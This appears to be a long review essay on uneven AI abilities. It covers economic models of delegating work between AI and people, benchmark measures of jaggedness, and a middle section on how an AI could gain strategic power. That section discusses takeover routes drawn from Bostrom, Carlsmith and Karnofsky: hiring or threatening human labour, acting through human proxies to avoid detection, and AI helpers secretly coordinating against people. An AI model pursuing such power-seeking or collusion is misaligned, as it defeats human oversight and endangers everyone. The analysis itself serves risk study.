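In an example from the paper's appendix, applied to 100 problems, the AI and the person can each solve the same 10, only the AI can solve another 30, only the person can solve another 20, and neither can solve the remaining 40 alone. If they can share only full solutions, they solve 10 + 30 + 20 = 60. If we extend the example by assuming that they could solve 30 of the remaining 40 by combining what they know, they would solve 90 when they can also supply each other's missing parts.

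Ide and Talamàs point out that the same model could describe two AI systems. The gain from one AI system delegating to another therefore depends heavily on whether the second can build on the first one's unfinished work. The model also assumes that the first system recognises its failures. If the AI mistook half of its failures for successes, the pair in the example would solve about 50 problems with full solutions instead of 60.

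### When fixing a weakness raises pay

In the model, machine time is plentiful and human time is scarce, so the person is paid the full value of what her time adds. Each solved problem is worth 1 and each attempt takes one unit of time, so her pay per unit of time is the share of passed-on problems that she solves.

Suppose the AI gets better at law, its weaker subject. It learns to solve 8 of the 20 problems that only the person could solve, and 22 of the 30 that the two could solve only by combining their knowledge. It now hands off 30 problems instead of 60.

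| Kind of help | Solved after passing on, before | Solved after passing on, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 20 of 60 (33%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Missing parts | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

In the first row, the person's pay rises even though the AI has taken over some of her work, because she would have wasted her time on most of the problems it no longer passes to her. In the second row, her pay falls because she was useful on every problem the AI stopped passing to her.

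In the first case, the person's pay rises only if the AI learns a larger share of the problems that neither could solve than of the problems that only the person could solve. In an intermediate case, where the person could supply the missing part for only some of the problems that require it, the improvement in this example would raise her pay as long as that share was below about 29%. Improvements in the AI's stronger subject raise pay in both cases.

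The January version, *The Turing Valley* (2026), also works out which AI would maximise people's pay. If helpers can supply missing parts and people are very strong in one subject, the best AI for workers is perfect in the other subject and as weak as possible in theirs. If helpers can supply only full solutions and people are very weak in one subject, the best AI is perfect at everything. A perfect AI can help workers in that model because they can work on problems themselves and ask the AI when they get stuck, there are always more problems worth solving, and the price of a solution never falls.

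Ide and Talamàs's result depends on those assumptions. In *Organizing Intelligence*, minimal AGI lowered wages because more output reduced the price, an effect Ide and Talamàs leave out. They note that if computing power were scarce, its owners would receive the gains instead of the workers. Their result identifies one force that can raise pay, but other forces could easily outweigh it.

Researchers often measure what people contribute by comparing a human-AI team with the AI alone, but this can be misleading. In the first row of the table, the team's lead over the AI falls from 20 problems in 100 to 12, even though the value of the person's time rises. To find that value, researchers have to divide the lead by the share of problems the AI fails to solve.

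Ide and Talamàs suspect that current AI systems are bad at combining partial solutions. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who finds that AI tools tend either to solve a problem or to fail without leaving useful partial progress. That may be true of hard mathematics, but people often correct and finish a draft that an AI system got half right, so whether a failed attempt is useful probably depends on the kind of work.

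### Why AI may keep a step it does badly

Both models assume that steps a system does badly should go to someone better at them. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer and colleagues explain why it can be cheapest to leave such a step to the AI. They model work as a fixed sequence of steps. The AI can do several consecutive steps, called a chain, without supervision, and a person checks only the final output. If that output is wrong, the AI starts the whole chain again.

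Suppose that a consultant has to produce a market report in three steps.

| Step | Time if the person does it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |
| Choose competitors to compare | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| Write the report | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |

If each step is assigned separately, the AI should do the first and last steps and the consultant should do the middle one. She would spend 10 minutes checking the data, 5 choosing the competitors and 10 checking the report, a total of 25 minutes. Choosing the competitors herself is four times as fast as leaving that step to the AI, because the AI needs two attempts on average and she would spend 20 minutes checking them.

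But if the AI does all three steps as a chain, she checks only the finished report. The chain also needs two attempts on average, so this takes 20 minutes, 5 fewer than before. When she does the middle step, she has to check the AI's first and third steps separately. Letting the AI do the middle step removes one of those checks, which saves more time than her advantage at the step does. In the paper's own example, the AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, and chaining still cuts the time from 35.4 units to 15.6.

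The example also shows why better AI can seem to have no effect for a while. The chain is faster than the 25-minute arrangement only if the AI succeeds at the middle step more than 40% of the time. An improvement from 10% to 39% would save the consultant no time. Once the rate passed 40%, she would hand over the step and stop checking the data, and every further improvement would save her time.

By the same arithmetic, the gain from AI depends on the order of the steps. If she could choose the competitors last, the AI could do the other two steps as one chain with a single check, and the whole job would take her 15 minutes.

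All this depends on quick and reliable checking. Demirer and colleagues assume that a chain takes no longer to check than its last step alone. If the finished report took 13 minutes to check instead of 10, the chain would take 26 minutes and the consultant should keep the middle step. They also assume that the check catches every mistake, but the consultant could easily miss a bad choice of competitors in a well-written report.

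Handoffs between people matter when firms can redesign jobs. Splitting a job lets a firm pay for expensive skills only where it needs them, but every split adds a handoff. This is why a professor wipes her own whiteboard even though a lower-paid worker could do it. If AI takes over the skilled parts of a job, the firm can give one worker a broader job without paying for so many skills. If AI writes the summaries that workers pass on, splitting jobs costs the firm less. Because AI can have both effects, the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

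### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested the short-run model on two datasets. The first is O*NET, an American database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks, which they combined with records of which tasks people use the AI model Claude for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers asked a language model to order them. The second is a catalogue of business processes with 13,482 steps, which practitioners had already put in order. For these steps, the researchers had to use the AI-use labels of the most similar O*NET tasks.

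In both datasets, the steps people use AI for come in longer runs than they do in 1,000 random shuffles. The runs are still short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes.

They also compared similar tasks in different occupations. After accounting for differences between occupations or types of task, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the one immediately before or after. This difference is sizeable because people use AI for only 13% of O*NET tasks overall. Using AI for a task two steps away made no clear difference.

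The evidence is weaker for the prediction that people use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. The prediction held for the business processes but not clearly for the occupations. Horton's summary of an earlier version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* lists it as supported by the evidence, so the October 2026 version is more cautious.

These patterns fit the model, but they would also appear if nobody used chains, because neighbouring tasks often resemble each other and someone comfortable using Claude for one is likely to use it for the next. The data don't show whether anyone gave Claude several steps at once and checked only the last. Demirer and colleagues say that the results are associations and don't establish cause and effect.

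### What data would tell the models apart

The models recommend different things for an AI system with one weak skill.

| Model | What to do about the weakness | Main obstacle | Effect of improving the weak skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | add a worker with the opposite strengths | coordination gets harder as the team grows | higher output per worker, same best team size |
| Ide and Talamàs | let the AI try first, then pass on its failures | the helper may be unable to use partial work | the helper's pay can rise or fall |
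| Demirer and colleagues | sometimes leave the step to the AI | every switch to a person adds a check | little until a threshold, then the firm reorganises the work |

All three obstacles could exist in the same firm, and existing data mostly can't show which one matters most in a given kind of work. For example, Imas and colleagues cite evidence that startups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than similar firms, which they read as a sign that AI is good at tasks but still bad at coordination. But their model counts AI copies as workers, so a firm with fewer employees may not be smaller by the model's measure. They recommend recording what firms spend on AI alongside their payrolls, and measuring how output changes as the number of copies grows while the computing power for each stays fixed.

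To test the model of Ide and Talamàs, researchers would need records of how often the next worker solves a problem after an AI system fails, and how often that worker uses the AI's unfinished work. An experiment could hide the unfinished work from a random half of these workers. If they did as well as the workers who saw it, the formula for full solutions would be the right one.

Chains are also easy to test by experiment. A firm could give randomly chosen teams an AI system that is better at one weak step and no better at any other. If Demirer and colleagues are right, those teams should sometimes stop checking the neighboring steps too, and the change should come suddenly once the AI is reliable enough. The same trial could vary how long the final check takes, since leaving a weak step to the AI quickly stops being worthwhile as checking takes longer.

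## Which abilities would be enough for strategic power

In the economic models, other firms may undercut an AI system, but nobody deliberately tries to stop it from operating, for example by cutting off its electricity. An AI system that tried to gain power over everyone else, or that served an owner who tried, would meet that kind of resistance. It would need the right abilities, and would have to get help with other tasks, while people were trying to stop it.

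The AI risk writers Nick Bostrom, Joseph Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky all think AI could gain strategic power, but they make different assumptions about how broad and how strong its abilities would need to be.

### One ability that leads to the others

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter most to an AI system trying to take control of the world. The first two columns of the table follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter. The third column gives ways each ability could make up for a lack of the others.

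| Ability | Main use | How it could make up for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | becoming more capable | build the missing abilities |
| Strategy | reaching distant goals despite opposition | plan how to acquire them |
| Persuasion | winning support, escaping control | get AI researchers to help |
| Hacking | stealing money, computers and infrastructure | pay for help with stolen money |
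| Technology research | weapons, surveillance, space transport | sell inventions |
| Economic productivity | earning money | hire people, rent computers |

The third column applies the case for delegation to power. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a system with a lot of money could recruit AI researchers if it were about as persuasive as a person, and that a brilliant inventor could grow rich with some basic ability to navigate the economy. Both routes require moderate skill at something else. A system that designs superb batteries but cannot follow a negotiation will probably sell them badly. This minimum skill is the floor that Morris and colleagues describe, and here too nobody knows how high it must be.

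Bostrom also counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A system that beats every individual hacker would not qualify if the world's security teams could together keep up with it. Given this definition, it is unsurprising that one superpower would be enough. But Bostrom thought it was unclear whether a system could get that far ahead in one area while remaining weak in others. An AI that specializes in engineering, for example, might need broad understanding to interpret requests, foresee how a design will behave in the real world and obtain materials.

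People could do those parts of the work instead. But if they knew what the work was for, much of the power would belong to them or their employer. A narrower system would leave more of the strategic power with whoever runs it.

### Beating the best humans at some tasks

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines an AI system as having "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system can consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they automate those tasks almost fully. The definition explicitly does not require AGI.

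Carlsmith's definition also requires the system to make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model must predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only the board, so it doesn't qualify. A system can therefore be bad at many tasks and still meet the definition, but it needs a broad understanding of the world.

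Carlsmith's definition is deliberately lenient. It includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and Carlsmith does not claim that a system meeting it could take over. Carlsmith has not yet found a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. If a precise definition were required, Carlsmith would choose a much stricter one, under which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. The lenient definition therefore identifies systems worth worrying about, but it only weakly supports the idea that superiority at, say, hacking and persuasion would be enough for strategic power.

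### Numbers in place of brilliance

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humans by outnumbering them. His argument doesn't assume that AI is better than people at anything in particular.

Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰/10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

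Each copy, however, can do anything a remote worker can do, which covers all mental work and leaves out only what requires a body. The argument is much weaker for narrow systems because every copy has the same weaknesses, as in the models of teams. If a system can program but can't tell whether someone is lying, running 300 million copies of it doesn't add that ability.

Narrow copies could still pay for the abilities they lack. If each of the 300 million earned $1,000 a year after paying for its computers, together they would earn $300 billion, enough to hire three million people at $100,000 each. But 300 million new programmers would drive down the price of programming, and the copies would need to be able to tell which of their employees were doing good work.

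Karnofsky also assumes that the copies work together to overthrow humanity. He asks only whether they would succeed, not whether AI systems would want to do this.

| Argument | Breadth | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | one of six abilities, which then supplies the others | better than the rest of the world combined |
| Carlsmith | some tasks that bring power, plus planning and a good model of the world | better than the best humans |
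| Karnofsky | all remote work | similar to skilled people, with hundreds of millions of copies |

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* falls between the first two rows because its criterion is one broad ability, strategy, at a level above that of the best groups of humans.

### The route through AI research

AI research, the first of Bostrom's six abilities, differs from the others because a system that excels at it could in principle build any ability it lacks. A system that was very bad at persuasion, for example, could design a more persuasive successor, so its initial weaknesses would matter only temporarily.

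Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, describes a scenario in which AI first automates most programming. Companies then use it to find better algorithms and chip designs, which make AI better and cheaper, until there are billions of virtual research assistants. These assistants automate most other mental work and design better robots, which take over physical work. Jones thinks the process could break down at any step, but that no step is out of the question.

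One possible obstacle is computing power. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four weeks writing code and one deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and the experiments run on the laboratory's computers for the other five. If AI writes the code instantly, the project takes six weeks. If AI also does the thinking instantly, it takes five. Research can go at most twice as fast until someone finds a way to run smaller experiments or buys more computers. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

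More computers may be hard to get. Carlsmith points out that improving a system that took enormous resources to train could take even more, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. A system could instead look for more efficient methods, but it would have to find them with the computers it already had.

Poor judgement about what to try makes the shortage worse. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, and one in ten succeeds when good researchers choose them, but only one in fifty when AI does. The researchers get ten successes a month and the AI gets two, even if it can think of a million ideas. The laboratory could make up for the AI's worse judgement with five times as many computers, but that would be expensive. Tests of AI's research judgement have so far given mixed results.

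The third assumption is that AI research can produce the specific abilities that are missing. Toner points out that code is much quicker to check than strategy. Automated research is therefore likely to improve the most easily measured abilities first, and these are often the ones AI is already good at. This would change if the research produced systems that learn much more from a little experience, because they could pick up politics as well as programming.

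Even with all three assumptions, the process might fade out. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each improvement leads to another 80% as large. Progress then levels off after a total gain of 10/(1−0.8) = 50 points. If each improvement instead led to another 110% as large, the gains would keep growing. Carlsmith notes that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why the process would not fade out, but he thinks AI could be dangerous even without an explosion.

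The argument from AI research is the best reason to think that narrow superiority could be enough to start with, although such a system would no longer be narrow by the time it took power.

### Many services and no general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects a similar acceleration without a single system at its centre. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, whereas most earlier work imagined one self-improving mind with goals. Each service does a particular kind of task, such as translating text or designing a machine part. Some services develop new ones when new tasks come up, so the collection as a whole can eventually do almost anything.

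In this model, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities as people need them, and no individual service has to have it. The tools that automate AI research can also be diverse and specialised. Under the model, a set of narrow systems can together do what a general one does, even at a superhuman level. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar case for combining specialists.

However, the finished collection of systems is extremely broad, and most of its power comes from that breadth. Drexler's model therefore supports the claim that no single system has to be good at everything, but not the claim that the whole collection could be bad at important things and still dominate.

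Drexler also denies that the collection of systems would behave like one agent with one set of goals. People would choose the tasks, and competition would give them little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Several systems could check one another, and Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent them from colluding. But in Karnofsky's scenario, the copies win only if they cooperate against people.

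That would keep an AI system from gaining power, but somebody would still direct the services. Drexler accepts that the services could empower malicious people and make dangerous general agents easier to build. His argument therefore does little to weaken the version of the strategic claim in which the owner gains the power.

The model's prediction about agents has held up less well than its account of specialised parts. Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling value over services. Companies now sell agents that accept a broad goal and work on it for hours, because many customers would rather not divide up the work themselves. Carlsmith had expected pressure towards such agents, because planning is useful for many tasks and training a planner may be the cheapest way to automate some of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler concluded that the abstract model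 fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what his report had anticipated. One language model can translate, program and give legal advice, so a single general system now often provides what customers see as separate services.

### Humans can use AI too

People can use AI systems to make up for their own weaknesses, just as an AI system might hire people to make up for its weaknesses. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems could outperform the best individual workers, even by a lot, without outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI systems that do what people want. Such organisations could also use AI to monitor and contain other AI.

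This matters especially if the AI system is narrow. People opposing it could run other copies of the same model and add human skills that the model lacks. As with the coder and the writer, their mixed team should beat the AI system alone for as long as it has a serious weakness.

An AI system can win despite a weakness, but an opponent may also find a way to exploit it. The first chess computers to beat the world's best players probably judged positions less well than those players, but their speed at searching through moves more than made up for it. In 2023, however, an amateur repeatedly beat a Go program that was normally far stronger than any person. The program was bad at noticing when its stones were being surrounded in a certain pattern, a weakness that another computer program had discovered and the amateur had learned to exploit. A business can often keep an AI system away from tasks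 it does badly, but in a conflict the opponent chooses some of the tasks.

The first of two main replies is that people's AI helpers might not be on their side. Karnofsky imagines AI systems around the world coordinating, including most of those that people were relying on for help. If that happened, there wouldn't be a balance of power even if many companies and governments had their own AI. This reply works only if the same fault affects nearly all the helpers and they cooperate without anyone noticing.

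The second reply is that people working with AI may be too slow. If an attack on a computer network takes seconds and a person has to approve each defensive step, the person delays the defence. The defenders can avoid this delay by letting their AI act alone, but then they need to trust it. A system with large, lasting weaknesses therefore seems unlikely to defeat people who have equally good AI, unless the system wins before they can organise, or their own AI fails them.

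### Intelligence does not automatically bring control

Bostrom begins his argument by observing that humans dominate the planet because their mental abilities slightly exceed those of other animals. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared brought no such power. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them, and the same might be true of an advanced AI and people.

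One candidate is the ability to accumulate knowledge over generations, which may have made humans powerful. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. AI systems can start with much of the knowledge that people have written down. But humans also needed institutions and tools to turn that knowledge into power, and people control most of those.

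Members of the reading group argued about an AI system that is superhuman at trading shares and nothing else. One worried that it could make trillions of dollars for its owners, who could use the money to fund more general AI, and that people might not stop it in time because it would look like an ordinary hedge fund. Another replied that people would sooner close the stock markets, or require buyers to sign on paper in person, than let one trader own everything. A third found an AI-run shipping company more worrying because it could operate in the physical world.

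The reply that people could close the markets has some merit. Money in a bank is useful only while the bank will pay it out, and a government can freeze an account. But closing a market is expensive, and someone first has to notice the problem and convince others. By then, a system that traded through thousands of accounts might already have spent its profits on computers and allies.

Institutions can also resist AI without meaning to. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) includes organisational and political change among the weak links that slow AI's effect on the economy. Hospitals, courts and armies may take years to trust an AI system with important decisions, which would limit even a very capable system.

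People may also hand over control willingly. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which work for food and entertainment but would seize power if they could. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections and plan military campaigns. Some people would use them despite the danger, and those who refused would lose elections and fall behind in business. An AI system that surpassed humans in only a few areas could gain influence in the same way if those abilities were valuable enough. The speed of the handover would then depend more on the least cautious of the important institutions than on the most cautious. The thought experiment can't establish how quickly real organisations would hand over authority, which is an empirical question.

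### Needing people to run the power stations

An AI system that can't operate machines in the real world depends on people who mine copper, repair power lines and make chips. If it killed or disabled them, it would eventually stop running. One example of a weak link in Jones's slides is the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML. An AI system that needed new chips would have to keep such suppliers working, or spend years replacing them.

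Rulers have always depended on people who grow their food and guard their palaces, but dependence gives those people power only if they can refuse together. Carlsmith lists several ways an AI system could get human labour, including wages, promises, persuasion and threats, and notes that it could gain most of its power peacefully by selling useful goods and services. Karnofsky adds that human allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities might not know who they were dealing with. Most workers at a power station would have no reason to strike, because they wouldn't know an AI system was using the electricity to gain power.

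The objection is therefore much stronger against a quick extermination of humanity than against gradual control. It also makes robots strategically important. Carlsmith emphasizes general-purpose robots and flexible automated factories because they would greatly expand what an AI system could build and do without human help. Until an AI system has them, people keep some ability to stop it, although using that ability could mean shutting down services they depend on.

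### Breaking one link

Jones argues that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up its risks. Making something useful requires every essential task to go well, so a single failure is enough to prevent it. An AI system that is superhuman at software engineering might add little to the economy by itself, but a malicious person could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

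Improving at a single task can help an attacker much more than it raises economic output. Suppose a payment system has 20 essential parts, and attackers have a 1% chance each year of breaking any one of them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If AI raises the attackers' chance to 50% for a single part, the chance that at least one breaks rises to about 59%. In an economy with 20 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half, by the formula in the growth model, an unlimited amount of one task would raise output by only about 5%.

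The difference is smaller when the attack also depends on several steps all succeeding. An attacker who must complete five steps, with an even chance at each, succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI makes one of the steps certain to work, this rises only to about 6%. Narrow AI is therefore most dangerous where a single difficult step has kept many people from doing harm. Jones makes the related point that nuclear weapons are manageable partly because so few people have them.

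Defenders can also lower an attacker's odds. If the vulnerable part of the payment system had a backup that attackers could break only 1% of the time, the chance of losing both would be 0.5%. But if both ran the same faulty software, one attack could break both. Defenders can use AI to find such faults first, but they have to fix every serious one, because an attacker needs only one that they missed.

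The asymmetry applies to damage but not to control. A group that could shut down the banks might extort money or concessions, but it would give everyone else a reason to unite against it. To govern a country, it would need tax collectors, engineers and soldiers who obeyed it, and the weak links that slow down the economy would also slow down the group.

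## How uneven AI abilities are on tests and on paid work

Whether a helper can make up for an AI system's weaknesses depends on how serious they are and whether anyone can identify them. The term "jagged frontier" comes from the 2023 experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants, which MIT Sloan summarised. AI improved the consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on another. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, stresses that the tasks looked alike, so the consultants could not simply avoid the ones that AI would get wrong. Researchers have since tried to locate the frontier by comparing models with people on tests and on paid work.

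### Comparing a model with people, task by task

Morris and colleagues propose measuring each ability against the spread of human ability. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how much people differ from one another:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

If human scores follow a bell curve, a z-score of 1 puts the model above about 84% of people, and a z-score of −1 puts it above only about 16%. Morris and colleagues call the list of a model's z-scores its jaggedness profile, and the standard deviation of that list its jaggedness index. The index is zero when all the z-scores are equal, whether they are above or below the human average.

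One example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 6.24 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | – | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The index fell because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics, where it had little room left to improve.

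Because of that lack of room, a model with perfect marks on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of only 0.47, however uneven its abilities were on harder problems. Morris and colleagues also suggest capping each z-score, for example at 3, so that one very large strength doesn't outweigh the rest. The cap makes profiles easier to compare, but it discards how far the model surpasses people, which is the information that matters most for narrow superiority.

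How uneven the models look also depends on which people they are compared with. AIME entrants have already done well in an earlier contest, while the human puzzle scores come from a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would look far stronger at mathematics and therefore more uneven.

Evaluators also have to choose which tasks to list. A short list of mental abilities is easy to read, but it is unclear whether a high score for memory predicts useful work. Practical skills are more relevant to employers, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them.

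### Ten abilities of an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures ten mental abilities by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for up to 10 points, so a system that matched the adult on all ten would score 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
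|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the scores are best read as describing AI in 2025.

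The total more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. GPT-5 could work with a long document while it was in the model's input, but it could not learn from one day's work and apply the lesson the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such a gap, because a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory.

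How much the gap matters depends on how the abilities combine. GPT-5's ordinary average is 5.7 out of 10. The harmonic mean, which Imas and colleagues use for teams in their model, is zero if any ability is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a measure that gives uneven profiles lower scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Developers make up for a model's missing memory by giving it a very long text to work from, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, because long texts take a lot of computing power to process and relying on them fails when a job takes weeks.

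That objection is fair if the aim is to measure a mind, but when predicting who gets the work, any workaround that works should count. An employee with a terrible memory who keeps excellent notes may still be a good employee. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation.

The ten scores also have a ceiling. A model that matches an educated adult at mathematics gets all 10 points, and would get no more for beating every mathematician. The scores are therefore good for finding weaknesses, but they cannot detect whether a model outperforms human experts in a narrow area.

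### When the average misleads the user

An average score can also mislead a buyer whose mix of questions differs from the test's. Suppose an AI system answers 95% of contract questions correctly but 65% of tax questions. It would score 80% on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) with equal numbers of each. It would be right 92% of the time at a law firm where 90% of the questions are about contracts and the rest are about tax, but 68% of the time at an accounting firm where those shares are reversed.

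Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, proves the general rule that a system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation most often gives it are those it handles worst. Gans therefore recommends that companies check their own mix of tasks before buying, and that developers publish scores by task type so that each buyer can reweight them.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans gives a reason to expect AI to disappoint users more often than it pleasantly surprises them. On a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, and the longer spans sag more. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, a user is more likely to land in a large gap in a model's knowledge than in a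 small one.

Doubling the number of pillars cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. This would explain why better models keep making surprising mistakes.

The argument depends on the benchmark counting every gap equally, whatever its size. A test with questions drawn at random from real work would land in the large gaps as often as users do, so it would give the right average. The problem therefore comes partly from how people build benchmarks. But even a perfect average wouldn't show users which gaps to avoid. Gans shows that a user who knows this may gain from a system that would be too risky to use blindly. Delegation requires the same knowledge, because someone has to decide which tasks to hand over.

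### One scale for every model

Instead of a profile, the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number that combines many benchmarks. This makes it easy to compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single scale gives a good idea of how fast AI is improving overall. But two models can get the same score with different strengths, and a rise in the score doesn't show which abilities improved.

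Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, for example, has agents go through a client's records, find problems that the client may have missed, and do the tax work. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. GPT-6 Astra, which held the record on Epoch's index until Fable 5.2 appeared, passes 4.8% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic recommends for well-defined everyday work, passes 10.8%, slightly more than Anthropic's larger model Fable 5.1. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that models still have much to learn, but that would not explain the models' ranking.

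Some important abilities may not be on any of the benchmarks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but lacking wisdom. He says it can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's opinion, supported by mostly negative comments from users. But a test with precise questions would miss this weakness, because the questions already state exactly what to do.

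### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

AI research offers an example of two closely related abilities at very different levels. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, using eight new research problems on topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model studies the result before proposing another. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Every model uses the same coding agent, so a model gets no credit for being good at programming.

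Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and the same computing budget but no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts worked on each problem, and the better result was the standard for comparison. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But models were uneven even within this one skill. A model's efficiency often differed by a factor of ten or more from one problem to another, which is the main reason the margin of error on the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

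The leading models' efficiency, or how quickly they reach a good answer, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of speeding up.

The experts still had some advantages. The best of them first repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive.

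*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a different kind of research judgement. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the better one. The correct answer is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred after discussing their disagreements.

On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be off by 10 points, so even Fable 5 may be little better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

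The human judgements are also an uncertain standard. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgements that researchers felt sure of, and only pairs with clearly different scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers could all have been wrong. But if they were right, the models failed on pairs where the better proposal should have been fairly easy to identify.

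The contrast is most likely due to feedback. In TasteVal, a model that makes a bad choice soon gets a low score and can try something else, whereas in TASTE it has to judge a project that might take months, and it sees no results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four of their problems. The efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, but with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

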